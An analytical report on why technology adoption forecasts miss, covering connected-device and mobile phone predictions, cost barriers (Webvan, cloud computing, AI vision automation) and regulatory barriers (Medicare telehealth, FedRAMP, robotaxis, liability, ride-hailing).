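According to Mehta (2010), in *Ericsson CEO*, Ericsson's Hans Vestberg forecast 50 billion connected devices by 2020, imagining radios in billions of machines, from pacemakers to cash registers and electricity meters. He also offered his own version of Amara's law, with two or three years as the short run and ten as the long run. His ten-year forecast was more than twice the actual number.

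In June 2015 Ericsson (2015) forecast 26 billion devices for 2020, roughly half its earlier figure of 50 billion. Total Telecom quotes the company as saying that the new figure confirmed it was "well on the way to reaching the vision of 50 billion connected devices". Ericsson had kept the 50 billion figure but dropped the date, so the forecast could no longer be proved wrong in any particular year.

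The world had 21.7 billion active connected devices in 2020, according to *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) by the market research firm IoT Analytics. About 12 billion of them belonged to the "internet of things" (IoT), which includes cars, home appliances and industrial equipment. The rest were phones, laptops and other computers. The forecast made ten years ahead was 2.3 times the actual total, the one made six years ahead was 1.9 times and the one made five years ahead was 1.2 times.

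Most of the error was in the forecast for new kinds of device. ABI Research expected 40.9 billion connected devices in 2020, of which 32%, or about 13 billion, would be phones, computers and other "hub" devices and the remaining 28 billion would be sensors and accessories. IoT Analytics counted roughly 10 billion phones and computers and 12 billion other connected devices. If the categories are comparable, ABI was about 30% too high on devices people already used and more than 130% too high on uses that firms and households had yet to adopt.

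The categories may not be comparable, though. ABI Research's *Cellular IoT Devices Will Hit a Global Total of 5.7 Billion* (2020) gives ABI's own figure for IoT devices at the end of 2020 as only 6.6 billion. Using that figure instead of IoT Analytics' 12 billion would lower the total to about 16 billion and make Ericsson's first forecast three times too high. Whether researchers count wireless headsets or tracking tags can change the total by billions, but none of these choices would bring it up to the forecast of 50 billion. IoT Analytics reported 9% growth in IoT devices for 2021, and even if all connected devices had kept growing at that rate, they would not have reached 50 billion until about 2030.

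### Mobile phones

Forecasters made the opposite mistake with mobile phones. AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories had invented cellular telephony, is said to have predicted 900,000 American subscribers by 2000. Later accounts agree on the figure and the target year but disagree about the forecast's origin. According to *McCaw/AT&T History*, the cable television company McCaw found it in 1981 among projections that AT&T had filed with the FCC. The marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia credit Bell Labs, while *The Development of Cellular Phones* dates the forecast to 1983. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, from the business newsletter So What?, credits the consultancy McKinsey. The account of the FCC filing is the most specific and plausible.

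The United States had 681,825 cellular subscribers at the end of 1986 and 1,230,855 at the end of 1987, according to the FCC's report, so the market passed AT&T's forecast for 2000 about thirteen years early. By 2000 the country had 109 million wireless users, according to Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be*. That was about 120 times the forecast. Time also describes a 1980 Motorola projection of 207,399 phones for 2000 in ten large American markets. It isn't clear whether that meant total sales, sales in one year or subscribers, but it was far too low in any of these cases.

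McCaw profited from AT&T's error. The company applied for cellular licences when they cost as little as $4.50 per resident of the area covered, and by 1983 it had won licences in six of the thirty largest American markets. The regulator, the FCC, gave the carriers more radio spectrum in 1986 because demand had exceeded expectations. In 1995 it wrote that in 1981 "no one predicted that the service would be as popular".

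In 1994 the FCC had a decade of subscriber numbers to work from, but its estimate that 54 million people would have mobile phones by 2000 was still only about half the actual number. The FCC correctly expected growth to slow but overestimated how much. Reaching 54 million from the 24 million subscribers at the end of 1994 required growth of about 14% a year, down from at least 43% in every previous year. Actual growth from 1994 to 2000 averaged about 29%. Assuming continued growth of 45% a year would have given about 220 million subscribers in 2000, twice the actual number.

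Forecasts of the worldwide total were also too low. Vestberg told Mehta that many executives and analysts had thought mobile phones would stop at a billion subscribers, but there were more than 4.6 billion subscriptions at the end of 2009. Some people held more than one, so the number of users was lower. Vestberg drew on this history when he talked about connected devices, and his industry's excessive caution about phones may have encouraged him to make bold forecasts for other devices.

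### How typical these errors are

People still repeat AT&T's mobile phone forecast of 900,000 because it was so wrong. A forecast that came within 10% of the outcome is less memorable, so a collection of well-known forecasts will make forecasting look worse than it is. Such a collection may also mislead about the direction of the errors. Sheth and Sisodia called the AT&T forecast a rare case of people wildly underestimating a new technology, but they were judging from the cases they knew. Measuring how large and how common such errors are requires a set of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

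In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists judge the forecasts. The panel found fewer than half good and timely, but judged about 80% of those in computers and communication correct. Kahn and Wiener had allowed a window of 33 years, however, so even a correct forecast could have been decades out for someone planning a factory or a budget.

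Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only two made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods produced more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones, and shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones. The three forecasts of connected devices for 2020 fit the second finding, since they became more accurate as 2020 approached.

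Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts drawn from experts had the highest proportion of events that actually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. Predicting that people will shop online therefore takes different skills from predicting how many will do so by 2010. A diffusion slogan is only the first kind of prediction, which may be relatively easy for digital technology. In the study, forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, although the data did not explain why.

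An earlier study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense reached similar conclusions, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The study found that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did, and it warned against forecasts that lack dates, measures or testable events. Carie Mullins wrote the study and co-wrote the 2013 paper with three others, so the two are probably not independent evidence.

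Vague forecasts also leave more room for generous marking. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his own predictions were right and only 3% wrong, with the rest close. Hinesight, a blog by the futurist Andy Hines, compares this with about 67% for Hines and his colleagues. Kurzweil marked his own predictions, so he decided what he had meant and what counted as close. A futurist might count a prediction that comes true several years late as close, even though it would be useless to an employer who hired staff for the earlier date. Albright's panel, which had not written the forecasts it judged, was much harsher, although it was judging older forecasts over a longer period.

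Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This seems to conflict with the common view that technology forecasts mostly expect events too early. Forecasters may still have been too optimistic overall, because an even split in timing doesn't rule out many forecast events that never happened. The finding also doesn't directly test Amara's law, which the nine forecasts in the table don't reliably follow. Forrester's five-year forecast was too high and AT&T's forecast of nearly twenty years was too low, as Amara would have expected, but Ericsson's ten-year forecast was too high and the FCC's six-year one was too low.

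Adding a few years to every predicted date to correct for hype would have improved Forrester's forecast for 2004 and Ericsson's for 2020. It would have made the mobile phone forecast worse, because the date it predicted was already thirteen years too late.

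## Cost: when the possible is not worth paying for

Forrester's forecast for 2004 assumed that households would start buying routine goods such as groceries online. By 1999 they could, and some did, but the delivery companies spent more on each order than it brought in. A technology that works can still lose money, and it may be profitable at one site but not at another.

### The adoption test

A firm gains from using a technology at a particular site, such as a shop or a factory, if

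yearly savings > yearly running costs + (set-up cost ÷ years of use)

Savings include any extra income. Set-up cost covers equipment, installation, training and adapting the technology to the site. A stricter version would add interest on the set-up cost.

Savings usually grow with the size of the site, while set-up cost often barely changes. Suppose that a scheduling system costs $50,000 to set up, lasts five years and costs $2,000 a year to run, or $12,000 a year in all. If it saves $500 a year per employee, a site with 24 employees breaks even. A site with 10 loses $7,000 a year, and one with 100 gains $38,000. If half of all employees work at sites with fewer than 24 people, use will level off at about half the workforce, even though the system works equally well everywhere. (These figures are invented.)

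Griliches found a similar ceiling for hybrid corn, which was not profitable on poor land. To estimate a ceiling, forecasters therefore need to know how potential users differ in size, as well as how good the technology is.

### Webvan and the cost of a delivery

Webvan, an American online grocer, opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in June 1999. Its founder, Louis Borders, expected to sell $300 million of groceries a year from one automated warehouse in Oakland and to make a profit there within six to twelve months. Within weeks, Webvan hired an engineering firm to build 26 such warehouses for $1 billion, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Webvan Could Have Learned from Tesco*.

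Webvan's Oakland warehouse could handle 8,000 orders a day. In the autumn of 2000 it was getting 2,350, at an average of $105 each, and it needed 3,300 to 3,500 orders of $110 to cover its cash costs, as Springer (2000) reported in *WEBVAN MISSES GOAL, STOCK FALLS TO NEW LOW*. A few months later orders had fallen to 2,160 a day, or 27% of capacity, according to Knowledge at Wharton. About half the people who tried the service never used it again.

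Low utilisation raised Webvan's cost per order, but the warehouse itself was a small part of the problem. It cost about $40 million, which over ten years is $1.37 per order at full capacity and about $5 at 2,160 orders a day. Some analysts put Webvan's loss at over $130 per order once they included depreciation, marketing and other overheads.

Delivery was harder to fix. A Webvan truck made 2.2 to 2.4 deliveries an hour. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare assume that each delivery truck cost $60,000 a year, or about $12 an order. The Grocer, a British trade magazine, cites an estimate of $25 an order. Webvan's gross profit (what it charged for groceries minus what it paid for them) was $15 on an average order of $81 in one early quarter, according to InternetNews' *Webvan*. At the same margin, an order of $105 would bring in about $19. That would leave about $7 for the warehouse, marketing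 and head office if delivery cost $12, but a loss of about $6 before those expenses if it cost $25.

The two estimates lead to different explanations of the failure. If each order brought in more than it cost to fill, Webvan had too few customers, and more of them would have saved it. An analyst at Prudential Securities took this view, blaming weak demand. If each order lost money, more orders would only have increased its losses. Ken Cassar of the research firm Jupiter Media Metrix estimated that Webvan spent $103 to buy, sort and deliver $100 of groceries, before marketing, equipment, warehouse upkeep and head-office costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Web Grocer, the Time Is Overripe*. His figure probably reflected delivery routes with few orders, so it may have overstated the cost of an additional order. Webvan's break-even target implies that extra orders did help, but too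 few came.

Either way, the company ran out of money. It lost $453 million on sales of $178 million in 2000, and it announced its closure on 9 July 2001.

*The last mile to nowhere*, published in strategy+business in 2000, identified the difficulty while investors were still funding such companies. Drivers' labour made up most of the cost of delivery. A website can serve a million more visitors at little extra cost, but a delivery company needs more trips to fill more orders. Packing customers closer together lowered the cost per delivery only slightly, while larger orders made each trip much easier to pay for. Using Forrester's forecast of online sales for 2004, the analysis still found that most large American cities would have less than $3,000 of online sales of physical goods per square mile per day, shared among all sellers. At that density, local delivery would have struggled outside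 New York even if the forecast had been right.

### How online groceries came to pay

The British supermarket chain Tesco sold groceries online at the same time as Webvan and mostly avoided the set-up cost. It tested the idea at a single store in 1996. Staff filled internet orders from the shelves of existing shops, picking up to six orders at once. Tesco charged £5 per order, which covered most of the added cost of picking and delivery, according to strategy+business. The fee also led customers to place larger orders. In 2001 analysts expected the online grocery business to make about $22 million in profit that year, though Tesco's online arm as a whole made a small loss in the first half while it launched other sites. Online sales were still less than 2% of the company's revenue.

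Webvan and Tesco used much the same ordering technology, so a forecaster who looked only at feasibility would have expected the same result from both. Tesco's service was worth its cost because the company already had the shops, stock and customers.

The online share of US grocery spending rose from under 15% in the third quarter of 2024 to over 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Brick Meets Click's *U.S. eGrocery Hyper-Growth Trend Driven by Dueling Fulfillment Innovations* (2026). The figures come from a consultancy's monthly survey of about 1,500 adults. Excluding orders sent by post or courier, the share was nearly 16%.

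Silverstein (2026), in *Grocery e-commerce and in-store sales head in opposite directions*, reports figures from the market research firm Circana for the four weeks to 4 October 2026. Online food and drink sales rose 15.5% on the year, while sales in physical shops fell 2.8% and total sales fell by less than 1%. These changes imply an online share of roughly 11 to 18%, so the survey's figure may be somewhat high. Both sources show online sales growing and shop sales shrinking.

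Walmart, which has nearly 40% of online grocery sales according to the survey, has worked more like Tesco than Webvan. It fills more and more online orders from its local stores, which are near much of the population, and gig drivers deliver many of them. Fortune (2025) reports that a third of its online customers have paid extra for express delivery, and that the online division earns high-margin income from advertising and data. Walmart's American online business made a profit in every quarter of its last financial year, according to FreightWaves' *Walmart e-commerce sales top $150B for first time*, though that profit includes everything Walmart sells online, not just groceries.

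Much of the improvement therefore came from using existing buildings and from other sources of revenue, such as advertising and fees for faster orders. Richer households also account for some of the growth. Those earning over $200,000 nearly doubled their online grocery spending between December 2023 and December 2025, according to Brick Meets Click.

Better warehouse technology did not solve Webvan's problem. Kroger, one of the largest American supermarket chains, built its own network of automated warehouses for online orders. In November 2025 it said it would close some of them and take a charge of about $2.6 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Kroger to Close Delivery Centers, Take $2.6 Billion Hit* (2025). A critic quoted by Grocery Dive said that too few people ordered and the drivers had too far to go, reasons that would also have applied to Webvan in 2001. The same model has done very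 well for Ocado in Britain, so the technology could be profitable where enough people ordered and were willing to wait.

### Renting computers and buying them back

Cloud computing turns most of the set-up cost of computing into a running cost. A start-up can rent a server for a few dollars a day instead of buying one, so small firms can afford computing that only large firms could justify before.

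A firm that already has working systems has to pay to move. Engineers may need to rewrite software, copy data, test everything and run the old and new systems side by side for months. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm spends $100,000 a year on its own servers and could rent the same capacity for $70,000. If the move costs $200,000 and the firm spreads that over five years, it pays $40,000 a year to save $30,000. A new firm with the same needs would go straight to the cloud. Email is much easier to move, so migration costs could be one reason far more EU firms keep their email in the cloud than rent computing power there.

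Renting can also become too expensive as a firm grows. The provider charges for flexibility, which is valuable to a shop whose traffic triples in December but nearly worthless to a firm whose computers are busy all year. If an hour of rented capacity costs three times as much as an hour of owned capacity, owning is cheaper for any machine in use more than a third of the time. By a similar calculation, Webvan used its warehouse too little to justify the cost.

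Some firms have moved back for this reason. The file-storage company Dropbox shifted most of its customers' files from Amazon's cloud to its own data centres in 2015 and 2016. Before its 2018 stock market listing, it told investors that the move had cut its costs by about $75 million over two years, after counting the cost of the new equipment. 37signals, which makes the project management software Basecamp, spent $3.2 million on cloud services in 2022. Its co-owner David Heinemeier Hansson wrote in October 2024 that the yearly bill had fallen to $1.3 million after the firm bought about $700,000 of servers. At that rate, the savings covered the price of the servers in under five months.

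Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither company is typical. They had steady workloads and engineers who could run their own machines, which a small manufacturer may not have. Companies that moved back and regretted it also have less reason to publish their figures. Still, the cases show that adoption can reverse when a user outgrows the conditions that made it worthwhile, which a logistic curve cannot represent.

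### What it cost to automate a task with AI

Estimates of AI exposure measure the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, but leave out cost. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds cost for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images.

The researchers picked 420 tasks that involve looking at something, such as checking products for defects, from a US government database of what each occupation does. They surveyed people familiar with each job about how accurate a worker has to be. From the required accuracy and the complexity of the task, they estimated the cost of adapting an existing vision model, running it and maintaining it for five years. They compared this with what firms of each size paid people to do the task, and counted the task as worth automating if the system was cheaper.

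Their example is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save 5 × $48,000 × 6%, or $14,400 a year in wages. The full model also counts benefits and other employment costs, which raise the saving to about $20,900.

The researchers assumed a set-up cost of $1,765,000 and upkeep of $242,840 a year, or about $596,000 a year over five years. They also considered a "bare-bones" version with free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, which would cost $165,000 to set up and $122,840 a year to maintain. The table applies both sets of costs to bakeries of different sizes. It leaves out interest and the cost of data and training, which would make the full system more expensive.

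| | 5 bakers | 50 bakers | 500 bakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving per year | $20,900 | $208,700 | $2,087,000 |
| Full system, cost per year | $596,000 | $598,000 | $620,000 |
| Bare-bones system, cost per year | $156,000 | $156,000 | $156,000 |

The full system is worth its cost only with more than about 145 bakers, and the bare-bones one with more than about 38. The computing power to run the full system would cost the smallest bakery only about $240 a year, so nearly all of the cost is for engineers.

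At the costs of the time, 23% of what American businesses outside farming paid for exposed vision tasks went to tasks worth automating. The bare-bones assumptions raised this share to 49%. Changing any other single cost assumption raised it to 33% at most, and assuming a system was twice as valuable as the worker it replaced raised it to 30%. Many tasks are spread thinly over small firms, so even a large fall in cost makes only a few more of them worth automating.

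The set-up cost is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from one earlier case study of a time-series prediction system, not a vision system, and the researchers applied the same figure to every task. About 40% of the tasks needed higher accuracy than any system in their cost data, so they had to extrapolate for those. The 23% is best read as a rough figure for custom-built vision systems in about 2023.

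### Shared services and general models

A small bakery doesn't have to build its own system. If a supplier sold one system to 1,000 bakeries of the same size, each bakery's share of the cost would be about $840 a year. As few as 29 bakeries could cover the full cost if they gave the supplier all their savings. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that if one system did each task for the whole economy, 88% of exposed pay would be for tasks worth automating.

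They doubted that suppliers would reach that scale soon. Selling to thousands of small firms is expensive, and they cited a success rate as low as 20% for sales of business software. Firms may also refuse to share the images a supplier needs for training. In their simulations, such services would automate a significant share of vision work within a decade if their scale grew by 20% a year, but would take several decades at 5% a year.

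General models, which handle many tasks without separate training, could remove much of the remaining set-up cost. Svanberg and colleagues thought this unlikely for vision for two reasons. They expected progress in such models to slow, but it has not slowed, and they thought a general model would not know a firm's own products. They described a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. A firm can now often avoid retraining by giving a general model its catalogue along with the photograph, but someone still has to keep the catalogue up to date and connect the model to the ordering system.

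The price of using general models has also fallen fast. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. That more than 280-fold fall is for a fixed level of quality. Firms have spent part of the saving on better models and longer tasks, which use many more tokens.

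A price cut on that scale would save the bakery almost nothing, because it would reduce the $240 for computing to about $1 but leave the $596,000 for engineers unchanged. General models matter to the bakery only if they remove the engineering. Each baker spends about half an hour a day checking ingredients, often while doing something else. An app that could spot bad eggs from a photograph would be cheap, but taking the photographs might use up the time it was meant to save. Avoiding that would probably require fixed cameras and software linked to the bakery's stock records, which someone would have to install and maintain.

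The same research group's most recent study, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), found that about 11% of the pay for exposed vision tasks was worth automating for individual firms. The figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 23%, because the new model lets a firm automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person, so the drop doesn't mean that AI became less worthwhile. But cheaper computing had apparently not made most vision tasks worth automating for firms acting alone. As before, the share rose sharply when many firms shared one system. Li and colleagues expect a considerably larger share once they include language models, which cover many more kinds of task.

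### Delay or cap

Defenders of the slogans can reply that because prices fall, cost can only delay deployment. For the small bakery, the full system's yearly cost has to fall by a factor of about 29 before it pays. That would take about five years if every part of the cost fell by 50% a year, 15 years at 20%, and about 32 years at 10%. On this view, the slogans are right about the outcome, and forecasters only have to estimate how fast costs will fall.

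The reply holds when the falling price is the main cost, or when many users can share the set-up, as with a chatbot that the supplier has already built and customers can open in a browser. Online groceries also give it some support. In 2001 Cassar called Webvan "10 or 20 years ahead of its time", and about 25 years later perhaps a sixth of American grocery spending is online.

It fails when part of the cost does not fall. Upkeep of the bare-bones system, mostly engineers' pay, is $122,840 a year, almost six times what the system could save on the five bakers' labor. Even if the software and computing were free, a bakery that had to maintain its own system would never adopt it. Svanberg and colleagues point out more generally that the parts of the cost that fall fastest soon stop mattering, and the slowest part then determines how fast the total falls.

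The slowest part of grocery delivery was the driver, and for business uses of AI it is often fitting a general system to one firm's data and procedures. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by the same researchers, gives this as the reason large firms adopt first. That cost may fall too if AI systems learn to do the fitting themselves, and general models already do some of it. Token and chip prices don't show whether this is happening, but forecasters could track what firms pay for installation and maintenance, and how small a firm can be and still profit from adoption.

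Accuracy can also keep costs up. Li and colleagues found that making a system good is fairly cheap, but going from good to nearly perfect can cost many times more. For many tasks, the cheapest arrangement is therefore to let AI do part of the work and pay someone to do the rest, including checking the output. They expect this to last in many jobs, even after prices fall. If they are right, nearly all firms could adopt AI while depth of use levels off well below 100%, and a survey of only whether firms use AI would not show that limit.

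## Regulation: when the possible is not permitted

Rules can keep a technology from being used even when it works and saves more than it costs. Bans and licensing requirements restrict who may offer a service. Payment rules determine whether an insurer or a public body will pay for a service that is legal. Approval queues delay each product until officials have examined it. Where liability is unclear, a firm is free to go ahead but cannot tell what it would owe if something went wrong.

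Costs usually fall a little each year, so when cost is what limits a technology, its use tends to grow gradually. But a rule can stay the same for twenty years and then change overnight, so use can stay near zero for all that time and then jump. A logistic curve fitted to the earlier years can't be used to predict when the jump will happen or how far use will rise.

### A payment rule: video consultations

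Psychiatrists in Nebraska were treating patients over a two-way television link in 1959, and by the 2010s most people carried a phone that could make a video call. Yet Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, paid for very few such visits. Under the old rules, according to *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), a guide from the health policy research organisation KFF, patients generally had to live in a rural area and travel to an approved site, such as a clinic, for the call. The practitioner also had to have treated them within the previous three years. Most city patients therefore did not qualify, and rural patients still had to leave home.

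In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the US health department waived many of these conditions. *Medicare Beneficiaries' Use of Telehealth in 2020* (Samson, Tarazi and colleagues, 2021) reports about 840,000 telehealth visits in traditional Medicare in 2019 and nearly 52.7 million in 2020, including phone calls and brief online check-ins. Telehealth went from 0.1% to 5.3% of all visits. Even if the number had doubled every year, that rise would have taken six years.

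The pandemic changed patients' behaviour at the same time as the rules changed, so the jump in telehealth visits doesn't show how much the rules alone had held them back. In-person primary care visits fell from nearly 7 million a week to about 3 million, and many of the patients who stayed away would have wanted a call whether or not the rules had changed. But the pattern of growth suggests the rules mattered. Telehealth visits rose 131-fold among urban patients and only 20-fold among rural ones, some of whom had already qualified. And 92% of patients took their calls at home, which Medicare had not allowed.

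A cleaner test came in October 2025, when the waivers, which Congress had only extended temporarily, lapsed during a government shutdown. Researchers at Brown University found that telehealth visits in the first 17 days of the month fell 24% in traditional Medicare and 13% in Medicare Advantage compared with July to September, according to PYMNTS. Medicare Advantage plans are private and have more freedom to cover telehealth. These drops probably understate the effect of a lasting change. Medicare kept covering mental health care at home, and some practitioners may have kept working in the hope that Congress would pay them later, as it did in November.

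After the jump in 2020, Medicare telehealth use fell and then levelled off. The *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, tracks the share of patients who had at least one telehealth visit, among those who received any care that Medicare covers by telehealth. That share fell from 48% in 2020 to 34% in 2021 and 29% in 2022, stayed at 25% in 2023 and 2024, and slipped to 23% in 2025. *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers* (Kyles, 2026) suggests that the shutdown and doubts about the waivers may explain the last drop. KFF describes current use as nearly twice the pre-pandemic level, but its baseline is the first quarter of 2020, which includes two weeks after the waivers began. The true increase since 2019 is much larger.

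Telehealth's share of visits is far lower than its adoption rate. Epic, a maker of medical records software, studied 411 million primary care visits and found that telehealth had stayed around 6–7% of appointments since mid-2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Telehealth plateaus in primary care*. The share also varies by type of care. In 2020, telehealth made up 38% of Medicare visits to mental health specialists but less than 3% of visits to other specialists, who more often need to examine the patient in person.

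The binding constraint is the obstacle that sets the pace at a given time, so removing any other would change little. Until March 2020 it was largely Medicare's payment rule. Since then it has probably been the nature of the care and what patients and doctors prefer. Someone who correctly predicted in 2019 that the rule would go would still have needed a separate estimate of how high use could rise.

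Medicare's telehealth waivers are still temporary. They expired again on 30 January 2026, and Congress then restored them retroactively and extended them to 31 December 2027, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. Congress has permanently lifted the limits on patient location only for mental health and addiction treatment. If it does nothing more, most of the old conditions will return on 1 January 2028. Telehealth use that year will therefore probably be either near today's level or well below it, and a forecast that averages the two would probably be wrong.

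### An approval queue: cloud services in the US government

In December 2010 the White House budget office told federal agencies to move their computing to the cloud where feasible. The White House's *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy*, published in 2011, cited agency estimates that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in IT spending was a "potential target" for the move. Kevin Plexico of the consultancy Input told E-Commerce Times that it would be "a long, long while" before yearly cloud spending reached that level. His firm expected it to be $1.44 billion in 2015.

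Federal agencies are supposed to buy only cloud services that have a security authorisation from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which began work in 2012. According to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, a provider had to find an agency willing to sponsor it or be selected by a board of chief information officers. It then put the required security controls in place, documented them and hired an independent assessor to test them. The sponsor or the board reviewed the results and decided whether to accept the risk. Other agencies could then reuse the assessment.

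A service should have no federal sales until it is authorised, and then any agency can buy it. The pace of adoption across the government depends on how many services are authorised, and that number was small for years. The first 40 authorisations took about three years. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the programme, completed 49 in fiscal year 2024, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025), and the average wait at the time was more than a year.

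By July 2025, FedRAMP had issued 114 authorizations that fiscal year, and GSA (2025) put the new wait at about five weeks. It credited the shorter wait to FedRAMP 20x, a new and more automated route, but only four services had come through 20x by then. Staffing is a more likely cause, since FedRAMP (2025) explains that the team had put nearly all its resources into clearing the backlog. By June 2026, FedRAMP listed 557 certified services, 37 of them from 20x.

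The five weeks may cover only the last stage of the process. In the first half of 2026, FedRAMP had 502 authorised services and another 75 in progress, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*. At the 2025 rate of about 11 a month, it would take more than six months to authorise those 75.

Authorisation also works like a set-up cost, and small suppliers have fewer sales to cover it. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) cites two small providers that spent between $367,000 and $3 million to upgrade their systems for authorisation. Housing department officials described a supplier that gave up its authorisation mid-purchase because keeping it cost too much, so the department had to start again with another. Authorised services still make up less than 1% of commercial cloud services.

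Federal spending on cloud contracts grew from $2.3 billion to more than $10 billion a year over the past decade. The government planned to spend about $140 billion on IT in fiscal 2025, so the cloud's share was roughly 7%, fifteen years after the strategy's estimate that 25% could move there. Input's forecast was probably too low, but it was much closer than the $20 billion figure.

These percentages are rough. Officials give each contract one code for its main purchase, so the data miss cloud services inside larger contracts and include other things bought under cloud contracts. GAO judged the data too imprecise for it to calculate its own total. Moving to the cloud is also supposed to save money, so agencies could replace $20 billion of old systems with cloud services that cost less. But recorded savings are small, with thirteen agencies reporting a total of $291 million by 2019.

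The queue was only one of several obstacles. Of the 24 agencies that GAO interviewed, 15 had trouble finding authorised services, but 17 struggled to manage cloud costs. Fifteen also blamed purchasing regulations, which fit poorly with services billed by use. Private firms in the EU face no such queue, yet few of them rent computing power. Some agencies also bypassed the process. In GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 admitted that they did not always use FedRAMP, and nine were using unauthorised services at the time of the 2024 audit. A faster queue will help, but it probably won't release the rest of the $20 billion alone.

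### A licence, or an unfinished car

Driverless cars needed both permission and working technology, so it is hard to tell which one held them back. In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on testing them, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016, Ford promised driverless cars for ride-hailing fleets by 2021, and Lyft co-founder John Zimmer expected them to carry most Lyft passengers within five years.

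Nothing close to this happened on time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). That business is substantial but still much smaller than Uber, which handled more than 200 million trips a week worldwide in 2024.

Comparing places with different rules helps separate regulatory delays from technical ones. Arizona opened its roads to testing in 2015 with few conditions, yet Waymo did not offer the general public rides without a person behind the wheel there until October 2020. With so few legal restrictions, most of that delay came from the technology. California required a series of permits, and Waymo could not charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. The gap of almost three years is a rough upper limit on the delay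 caused by California's rules. The rules probably caused less delay than that, because San Francisco is harder to drive in than the suburbs of Phoenix.

In October 2022 Ford shut down Argo AI, the driverless car company it had funded, because it thought profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off, so its forecast failed for reasons unrelated to permits. New York is a more plausible case of regulation delaying deployment. When Waymo began testing there in 2025, state law required a person behind the wheel, although its cars were already carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix. Even without that law, winter weather and Manhattan traffic might have kept the driver in place for a while.

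Regulators can also withdraw permission in a day. In October 2023, two months after California let General Motors' subsidiary Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo continued to operate in San Francisco under the same rules.

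On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, even in states where the ban did not apply. This suggests that the technology limited freeway driving more than the ban did, since Waymo might well have stopped without it. Its cars kept driving in cities. Waymo's own analysis found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Regulators may still react to failures like those on the freeway, even when a system is much safer than people on average.

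### Liability that nobody can price

If a firm can estimate what accidents will cost, liability is an ordinary expense, and an insurer can charge a premium for it. Liability is harder to manage when nobody can make that estimate. In the 1950s American reactor makers and electricity companies had a working technology, but private insurers would cover only about $60 million per accident, and a serious accident could have cost far more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the total. Companies went ahead with commercial plants, but orders did not surge until the mid-1960s, so the law removed one obstacle among several.

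Governments rarely settle liability for a whole industry in this way. More often, courts settle it case by case. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Other firms could learn from the ruling that they answer for what their chatbots tell customers, but not what a hospital would owe for a diagnosis that an AI system missed.

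EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability law that treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was negligent. The law increases the damages AI companies may have to pay but also makes those damages easier to predict, so it could slow some uses of AI and speed up others.

### Growing before the rules: ride-hailing

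Ride-hailing companies started operating before regulators permitted them to. Uber launched in San Francisco in 2010, and within months city and state regulators ordered it to stop running an unlicensed taxi service. It dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2012 Lyft, Sidecar and Uber began letting people drive passengers in their own cars. California fined each company $20,000 that November, then in September 2013 created a legal category for them, with rules on insurance and background checks. Uber completed its billionth ride at the end of 2015.

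The drivers, cars and phones already existed, so a ride-hailing company could enter a new city in weeks. Taxi law did not clearly cover an app, and the fines were tiny compared with the revenue at stake. By the time officials were ready to act, many voters were using the service. Medicare had much more power over video visits because it could hold them back by not paying for them. The government had similar power in the federal cloud market because it was the customer.

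Rules enforced after ride-hailing had launched still restricted it. Courts in several European countries banned Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, and in 2018 New York City stopped issuing most new ride-hailing licences. Rules like these affect how widely a service is eventually used more than when it starts. Regulators can also choose to let a service grow before regulating it, as Kenya's central bank did with mobile money in 2007.

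### Which pattern AI software follows

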